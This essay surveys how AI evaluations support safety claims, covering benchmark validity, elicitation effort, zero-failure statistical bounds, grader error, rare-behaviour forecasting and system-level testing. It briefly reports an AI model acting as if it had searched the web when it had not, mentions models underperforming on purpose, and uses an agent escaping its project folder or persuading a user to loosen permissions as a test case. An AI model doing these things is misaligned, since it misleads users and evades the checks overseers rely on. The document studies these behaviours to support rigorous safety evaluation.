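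Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because these benchmarks test for qualities such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

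Reusing convenient material can also limit what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

They also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. Its designers said that the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, but did not measure how much each contributes. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because their training data included the original questions. A high score may therefore overstate a model's ability in school mathematics, and it is even weaker evidence of general logical reasoning.

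The percentages are approximate because most papers had only one specialist reviewer, and where two reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out tests that companies develop without formal peer review, and safety reports rely on many such tests.

Bean and colleagues studied what designers wrote about their benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same quality should produce similar rankings. The researchers dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on how the model formatted its answers, leaving 48.

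Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many of the correlations between rankings were close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore report that its model ranks high for refusing harmful requests when another refusal benchmark would rank it low. Among capability benchmarks, rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests, so a "reasoning" score may add little to a "knowledge" score.

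The scoring method also mattered. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect of a shared concept disappeared when the researchers grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used a language model as the judge.

The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for recent commercial models, so readers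 could mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

Low correlations do not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Bias may be several different things, and good tests of different kinds of bias need not agree. Capability tests may agree with each other because a general ability helps with all of them, and the analysis did not remove the effect of that ability. The study also excluded tasks with more than one exchange, so it has no direct evidence about tests of agents. The coding company could make a similar check by running several agents on test T and on another test of destructive actions to see whether both tests rank the agents in the same order.

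### What a failed test leaves open

A genuine success shows that a model has an ability but reveals little about when the model will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A failure is harder to interpret. Stein-Perlman notes in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that a model may fail only because it gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format, and users can fix both problems.

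How successes are counted can change a test result on its own, as it did for Google DeepMind's score in AI research. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. If a model with that success rate gets only one try, it fails nine times out of ten and appears to lack the ability.

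More recently, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied how much scores depend on the amount of computing a model may use during a test (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added existing results from two cybersecurity evaluations. On the five main benchmarks, the limit for each attempt was between 5 million and 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), ten to a thousand times the usual limits. The models could summarise their earlier work to save space and submit new answers repeatedly. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, they learned whether each answer was correct.

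Scores on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones, kept rising as token budgets grew well beyond the usual limits. Newer models generally scored higher with large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. Extra tokens helped much less on some benchmarks, so a developer can't apply one correction to every low score.

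Whether feedback on each answer is realistic depends on the harm. A hacker quickly finds out whether an attack has worked, but someone designing a dangerous chemical may get no such feedback. On the other hand, McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on any benchmark and regard their results as a lower bound on what testers could elicit.

Academic papers are also a risky source for claims that a model can't do something. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. The typical paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one then available on a capability index, but many of the test dates were estimates.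 Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the typical gap was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* did not repeat any of the tests, so some of the reported failures may also occur in newer models. Still, before citing one of these papers as evidence that a model can't do something, a developer should check which model and settings the researchers used.

A model may also underperform deliberately. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which reviews about 100 critiques of benchmarks, lists this as one of the problems.

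None of this is evidence that a model has a dangerous ability its testers missed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden ability exists. Tests can also exaggerate danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether evaluations overestimate or underestimate chemical and biological risk, partly because they generally assess one tool at a time, while a real project might involve several AI systems.

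### What an inability claim needs

Suppose the coding company wants to claim that its agent can't get out of the project folder. It found no holes in the operating-system permissions, but it may have missed one, so it also wants evidence that the agent lacks the skill to break out.

Testers should try at least as hard to bring out a skill as anyone who might later want to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes several methods. Evaluators can test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that make it refuse, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. They can also give the model tools or make small changes to its weights. This work takes time. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of how long a task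 AI agents can complete. It put less effort into the others and treated their results as lower bounds. A report that claims a model can't do something should likewise say how hard the testers tried, because failure after three weeks of work is stronger evidence than failure after an afternoon.

The agent also needs several attempts at each task, and one success should count as a pass. If it has a 10% chance of breaking out on each independent attempt, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and about a 4% chance that thirty will. The right number of attempts depends on what happens after a failed attempt in real life. An agent that works for thousands of customers has many chances, but an intruder may have only one if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

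Tasks meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability should be easier than the real danger. Part of Anthropic's case for its hacking exercises was that a model that can't do them is unlikely to manage a real attack, because real systems usually run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated intrusion. The coding company could tell its agent about a known hole in an old operating system and explain how to use it. If the agent still fails, it probably can't find and use a new hole by itself. A very hard test would be less useful, because an agent could fail it and still be able to get out of an ordinary folder.

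This reasoning works only if the easier task is a necessary step towards the harm. An agent that is very bad at exploiting software might persuade a user to change the permissions instead. The company can test for that too, or limit its claim to technical methods of escape.

The company should decide before testing which result would make it give up the claim. A single escape using the known hole could be enough.

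Finally, the claim needs a margin for improvements after release. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that stronger models wrote for weaker ones. On tasks testing theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, the best scaffolds corrected about 83% of the errors the weaker models made without them. The stronger models typically needed only five trial evaluations to build a scaffold. The tasks were harmless puzzles, and much of the reasoning could be turned into rules, so the same gain is unlikely in every field. The result still shows that a model's performance can improve greatly without any change to the model.

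Nobody has a reliable formula for the size of the margin, but reporting scores across a range of computing budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, gives some guidance. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers have not found the limit of the ability and should leave a wide margin. If the score has levelled off, they can leave a narrower one, unless a time limit or a cap on the number of steps stopped it from rising.

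If all the tests go well, the company still shouldn't write that the agent is unable to escape. The evidence would support a restricted claim such as this:

> Version 2.1 never got out of the project folder, even though there was a known way out. It had shell access, written hints and thirty attempts at each task, and it never refused.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Passing an easy test does not show that a model can cause the harm, but its developer can no longer use the test to argue that it can't. If the agent used the known hole successfully, the company would not know whether the agent could find a new one, and would need another test or argument.

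Published evaluations have reached this point in several areas. As Stein-Perlman notes, Anthropic wrote in reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that the scores were below its threshold and did not mention the earlier judgement. An influence-campaign test that Anthropic reported in September 2026 also appears saturated. Claude Mythos Preview passed every task in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, according to *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card.

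Evaluators sometimes keep using a test after it has stopped being informative. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

The obvious remedy is a harder test, but it leaves less room for error. If a model fails an exercise far easier than a real attack, its developer can still be right that the model couldn't carry out the attack, even if better elicitation would have let it pass the exercise. If the test is almost as hard as the attack, a model that fails might succeed at the attack with a slightly better scaffold. A developer can also compare the model with people, as Anthropic does with its own researchers. That comparison will remain informative for some time after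 models pass the current benchmarks, but outsiders will find it harder to check than a score.

Publishing the result for each question as well as the total score would make it easier to see when a test is becoming less informative. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends this and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million model responses to over 160,000 benchmark questions. When only the total is published, readers can't tell whether a higher score means the model has improved or has seen the questions in training. With the individual results, they can look for patterns that suggest it saw the questions, and examine what it still gets wrong. If the model fails only on badly written questions, the test no longer gives the developer evidence that the model lacks the ability, even though the score is below 100%.

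## Calculating how strong a claim a sample of tests can support

Suppose test T does measure destructive actions, its tasks are a fair sample of customers' work, and the agent completes 1,000 of them without doing any damage. The agent's true rate of damage may still be above zero, because an agent that does damage in 0.1% of tasks would complete 1,000 of them without damage about 37% of the time. The company needs to work out the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the test result.

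### From no failures to an upper limit

Let $p$ be the share of tasks in which the agent does damage. It completes one task safely with probability $1-p$. If the tasks are independent, so that knowing the result of one wouldn't help anyone predict the next, it completes $n$ tasks safely with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

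$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the $3/n$ rule whenever they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

| Clean tasks | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
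|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

After 1,000 clean tasks, the company can claim a rate of at most 0.30%. To support its claim of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 clean tasks in total. The largest of eight widely used safety test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts, too few to support a limit of 0.1% even with a perfect result.

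A small sample can be enough to support a loose limit. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the formula to plan a trial of treatments that might protect patients from hearing loss caused by the cancer drug cisplatin. The drug can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the extra treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, zero false alarms in 20 cases gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, within the 20% tolerance set beforehand.

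If testing finds one failure, the upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. One destructive action in 3,000 tasks gives a limit of 0.16%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the company would need about 4,740 tasks with one failure, or 6,300 with two.

The company may be tempted to keep testing until the results support its claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies AI control policies in simulated environments, recommends adding tests only while early results suggest that certification is still feasible. This saves effort, but extra tests after a bad result also give the agent a second chance to pass. Suppose the company plans 3,000 tasks and extends the test to 4,740 if exactly one fails. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

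Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The method focuses on new kinds of failure because developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they know. The limit remains valid however often testers check the results and whenever they stop. The calculation works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a given value. Each session without one adds to the gambler's winnings, each new kind reduces them, and large winnings are evidence that the chance is below that value.

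In a trial on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Roughly the same number of tasks without a particular kind of failure would support a limit of 0.1% on that kind, so a long test can still leave a substantial chance of failures of a kind not yet seen.

### What the rate means at scale

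If customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day, a true rate of 0.1% means 100 destructive actions a day. The 0.30% limit would allow about 300. If the company wanted to promise an average of no more than one a day, it would need a limit of 0.001%. Supporting that limit would take about 300,000 test tasks with no destructive actions, which is as many tasks as customers give the agent in three days.

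Even an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit would produce about 100 incidents on the first day, so anyone checking customers' logs could soon tell whether the claim was badly wrong, but only after customers had lost the data.

The 300 a day is an upper limit, and the company shouldn't use it as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using a cautious upper bound in later decisions can backfire. Suppose the previous version of the agent has a well-established rate of 0.2%, and the new one has completed 1,000 tasks cleanly, which gives an upper limit of 0.30%. A manager who compared those two numbers would keep the old version. Yet an agent with the old version's rate would complete 1,000 tasks cleanly only about 14% of the time, so the new one is probably safer.

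Winkler and his co-authors prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated belief about the rate (a prior) and updates it with the results. They want the prior to include what people already know, partly because priors meant to be neutral can give different limits. With 1,000 clean tasks, one common neutral prior gives an upper limit of 0.30% and another gives 0.19%. Anyone who uses a prior in a safety report should therefore explain where the prior came from. The simple bound needs no prior, so outsiders can check it more easily.

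### When test tasks resemble one another

Test designers often write a small number of templates and produce many variants of each. Suppose the company's 3,000 tasks come from 150 templates with 20 variants each. If the agent leaves the files alone in one variant, it will probably also do so in another where only the file names differ, so the second result adds little evidence.

Statisticians measure this resemblance by the within-cluster correlation, $\rho$, the share of all the variation in results that lies between templates. It is 0 if results from variants of one template are no more alike than results from unrelated tasks, and 1 if they are always the same. With $m$ variants per template, the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$. The effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language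 Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s on surveys, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

Assume a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then

$$1 + (20-1)\times 0.2 = 4.8$$

and the 3,000 tasks are worth about 625 independent ones. Putting 625 into the zero-failure formula raises the limit from 0.10% to about 0.48%. Writing more variants would hardly help. By this formula, 150 templates can never be worth more than 750 independent tasks, however many variants each has. The company would do better to write new templates.

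The 0.48% is a rough figure. Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation for variances, and that an effective sample size doesn't strictly belong in a formula for independent tests. She recommends reporting the ordinary bound alongside one from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, which lets each template have its own failure rate. With the same correlation of 0.2, the beta-binomial gives a limit of about 0.26%. Both figures are well above 0.1%, so neither supports the company's claim, but a report should state which method it used.

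A test with no failures also can't be used to estimate the correlation, because when all 3,000 results are the same, there is no variation to divide between and within templates. The company has to estimate it from other data, such as an earlier version's failures on the same templates. Depending on that estimate, the limit from the effective-sample method ranges from 0.10% with no correlation to 2.0% with complete correlation.

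Published correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per underlying rule. The correlation between questions based on the same rule averaged 0.896, so the whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Correcting for this made its intervals about six times wider, and three leading models with similar scores could no longer be distinguished.

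Neither number would necessarily suit destructive actions, because a correlation based on common mistakes may be wrong for rare ones. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the effective sample size depends on the question as well as the data. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the middle of a distribution and 621 for estimating its 95th percentile.

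Clustering also affects what counts as a test. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from a human attacker as one trial if the attacker adapts each prompt to the model's last reply. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which she also cites, 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report didn't include the number of harmful responses, so readers could calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

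### The questions in the test and others like them

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

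A claim about a fixed set of questions and a claim about the wider population of questions need different intervals because they have different sources of uncertainty. For the fixed set, the uncertainty arises because the model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another. Running the test many times reduces this almost to nothing. For the wider population, other questions might also have produced a different score, and repeating the same questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

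Keller and colleagues used simulated data and the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. In the GPQA-Diamond results shown in NIST's summary, *New Report*, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

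The report also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but they were more consistent on individual questions about simple tables than on those about logical fallacies.

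The coding company's claim is about tasks that customers haven't written yet, so it needs the generalized interval. Running 150 tasks 20 times each could show that those 150 are safe, but would support a much weaker claim about other tasks. A mixed model wouldn't help if no runs failed, because fitting one also requires some failures.

Running each task several times can still show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study of 14 models, recommends repeated runs for this purpose. If the failures are consistent, the developer can work on those tasks or block them. An agent with the same average failure rate that fails on different tasks each time is harder to make safe.

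### Mistakes by the grader

All these limits assume that the scorer notices every failure. In a test of thousands of tasks, the scorer is often another language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw rate from an imperfect grader is generally biased, and corrects it with error rates measured on examples that people have also labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead:

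$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on the true failure rate, and $\alpha'$ is the matching limit on the rate of flags. TPR is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless tasks that it flags.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of destructive actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. An agent at the 0.1% limit would then be flagged on 1.079% of tasks. In 3,000 tasks, it would get about 32 flags and a perfectly safe agent about 30, a difference far too small to detect. For rare failures, people therefore have to check the flags. This removes the false alarms, but the grader still misses 20% of failures, so the company needs about 3,750 tasks without a confirmed failure instead of 3,000.

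The company also needs evidence that the grader catches 80% of failures. A clean test contains no known failures for the grader to catch, so the company could plant some. If the grader caught all 50 of 50 planted failures, the zero-failure formula would put its catch rate at 94% or higher. Even with a 94% catch rate, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tasks would rise to 0.106%, just over the threshold. Real failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Asking the same grader about each task several times is a poor substitute because its repeated judgements are correlated, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes.

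Li and colleagues measured how much more testing is needed to allow for an unreliable grader. When people checked only a sample of the grader's labels, the method needed 896 human labels on average instead of 3,045, but the number of sessions rose from 3,045 to 8,943. Human checking is often the expensive part, so a company may accept the extra sessions.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

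Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this by getting more information from each query. A model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one in 2% of attempts. This percentage is the query's elicitation probability. The researchers measure it for a few hundred or thousand queries and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value among many more queries.

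The prediction relies on a regularity in extreme values. They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and write $Q(n)$ for the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the scores should lie close to a straight line:

$$\log(1/n) = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores, then extend the line to get the forecast. They can also use the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment.

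They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

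The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption. Most of their tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance that the model gives any useful instructions takes many samples per query. The largest deployments they simulated were a thousand times the size of the test, but real ones may be millions of times larger.

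*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The researchers had new models continue users' conversations with an earlier model, and used the rate of misbehaviour in the replies as the forecast. Across 60 forecasts for three GPT-5-series models, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). That correlation is mainly evidence that the method can separate common misbehaviours from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were usually more accurate where rates had changed substantially.

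Its least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering can reduce. Until then, a company that based an upper limit on such a forecast would need a wide margin.

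Even a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for their overrepresentation. The coding company could do the same by testing extra tasks that involve live databases, provided it knows how common such tasks are in customers' work. Neither approach would catch a failure that becomes possible only when the agent gets a new tool.

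## Extending results from a model to the system people use

When the coding agent gets a new tool, its model stays the same, but the product can now do damage that no earlier test covered. Vishwarupe is also the lead author of a paper about this problem, which came out in the same month as TRACE. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write that

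$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $B$ is the behaviour of the deployed system, $M$ is the model's weights (the numbers set in training), $S$ is the scaffold and $C$ is the context, meaning who uses the system, for which tasks and under what oversight.

One example is a pair of clinical products built on the same model. Product A passes each question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and returns its first answer. Product B makes the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone gives a single result, which can't describe both products.

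This argument proves that the model alone doesn't determine the behaviour, but not that the scaffold always matters much. If the model knew nothing about one of the drugs, both products would probably miss the interaction, unless one of them could look it up. Some behaviours may hardly change between scaffolds, and a test of the model would predict those well. Evaluators have to find out by experiment which behaviours these are.

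### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels at which evaluators can collect evidence about alignment.

| Level | What evaluators examine | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | What training did to the model | The developer trained it to ask before deleting files |
| Response | Its output when the input is fixed | It suggests a safe command when a prompt asks how to free up disk space |
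| Interaction | How it takes part in a longer exchange | It asks which files "clean up" covers and still remembers the answer an hour later |
| Deployment | How the whole system works within an organisation's rules, workflow and oversight | It destroys customers' data without permission in at most 0.1% of tasks |

The company's claim is at the deployment level. Test T runs the agent through whole tasks with its tools, so it provides more than response-level evidence, but it involves no customers and puts no real data at risk. To support the claim with this test, the company needs a reason to think that customers' habits and permissions won't make the agent more destructive than it was in the test.

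### What alignment benchmarks leave out

To see which levels existing tests cover, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks. Two trained coders from outside the author team read each benchmark's documentation and gave it 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (explicitly measured) on eight dimensions:

- whether the model clarifies vague requests
- whether users can steer how it reaches an answer
- whether it helps users verify the answer
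- whether it keeps track of earlier turns in a conversation
- whether it builds a shared understanding with the user
- who has to notice and repair misunderstandings
- whether it adapts to the individual user
- whether the test includes realistic policies, review and accountability.

The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 marks (κ = 0.87 after allowing for chance). None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether the model helps users verify an answer, for example by citing sources or stating its uncertainty. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, got any mark for steering, a 1.

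Four of the benchmarks focus on interaction, but they measure different parts of it. Only CURATe fully measures adaptation to the individual user, only Common Ground measures who repairs misunderstandings, and only τ-bench fully measures realistic workflows. Using real conversations doesn't guarantee wider coverage. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million conversations between people and chatbots, but scores only a single response to each task.

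The researchers selected the 16 benchmarks in the audit, and benchmarks they left out may score verification. The zero for all 16 also depends on a strict reading. One coder gave HELM, a large collection of tests, a 1 for its measures of explanation, but the final score was 0 because those measures serve researchers, not users. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their dimensions come mostly from research on how people work with computers, and that a list based on other safety research would reveal different gaps. Even so, a safety report that relies on these benchmarks has no evidence for a claim such as "Users can check the agent's plan before they approve it."

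### One scaffold with three models

The audit does not show whether the missing measurements would change anyone's conclusions. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout the same 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four scaffolds, which produced 180 transcripts. The scaffolds were only system prompts. One left the model as a plain chatbot, another told it to clarify the request first, a third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and the fourth told it to add its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer.

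Coders who didn't know which scaffold had produced a transcript scored it on three of the eight dimensions: clarification, steering and verification. Twelve of the prompts were deliberately vague. These are the average verification scores on those twelve, out of 2:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
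| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The verification scaffold raised Claude from 0.42 to 2.00, with full marks on all twelve prompts, but left GPT-4o at 0.33. Llama scored lower with the scaffold than as a plain chatbot, though the differences between Llama's four scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A company that tested the scaffold with Claude and then switched to a cheaper model can't assume its users would still get help checking answers.

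The experiment was small, used models that newer ones have overtaken, and left five of the eight dimensions unscored. The GPT-4o result looks particularly fragile. To illustrate the scaffolds, the paper prints a GPT-4o conversation about blood pressure medicine and potassium that isn't from the blinded test. That conversation used the same scaffold and the paper gives it full marks for verification, so GPT-4o can apparently follow such instructions at least sometimes.

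The coders also judged only the text. Nobody tested whether readers could use it to catch mistakes, and they might not always do so. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with help from a model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. The model would have earned credit for verification support by citing sources, so a high mark for verification support doesn't establish that users will check the answers.

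### Comparability and product data

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model under the same fixed set of scaffolds, which would keep the results comparable. They are responding to the objection that results from whole systems are hard to compare because every product has its own prompts, tools and users, whereas anyone can run a model through a public benchmark. They also argue that a comparable score is weak evidence if it measures the wrong thing.

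Their data show why the set needs more than one scaffold. Llama had the highest verification score among the plain chatbots, but Claude was far ahead with the verification scaffold. A buyer who saw only the first comparison would choose Llama, while one who saw only the second would choose Claude. A fixed set is still only a sample of scaffolds, so a company whose scaffold doesn't closely resemble one in the set would have to run its own test.

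Another objection is that companies already evaluate their deployed systems by logging what users do and testing different versions on different users. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, response times and completed tasks show whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. That is true of those measures, but a company can record others. For example, logs of lost files would be more direct evidence about the coding company's claim than any benchmark.

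Logs must be carefully designed to support a claim, as Lin and colleagues show with more examples from self-driving cars. US crash reports don't include how far each company's cars drove, so a company with more cars on the road would tend to report more crashes even if its cars were equally safe. An analysis of Waymo's cars did better by calculating the crash rate over 7.14 million miles driven with only passengers on board and comparing it with the rate for human drivers. Its conclusions still apply only to similar places and driving conditions.

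The coding company would similarly need to record how many tasks customers ran, with which version and which permissions. It would also need a way to find losses that customers don't report, perhaps by checking a random sample of tasks. These logs exist only after release, so before then the company has to rely on tests, or on logs from an earlier version and an argument that the new one is similar enough.

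### What people achieve with a model's help

Users are part of the context $C$, but tests of a model alone leave them out. In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, separate from their review of benchmarks, 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models correctly identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) lists the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

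*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* reports that a control group without AI did as well as people who used AI at deciding what care to seek, and better at identifying the condition. It attributes this to users and models exchanging incomplete information and to users having trouble acting on the models' suggestions. The model-only test avoided the first problem by giving the models carefully prepared descriptions.

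The 94.9% figure supports the claim that these models can usually identify a condition from a good description, but the study is evidence against the claim that they help members of the public identify their own conditions. A newer model, or a product that asked better questions, might do better, but its developer would have to show that.

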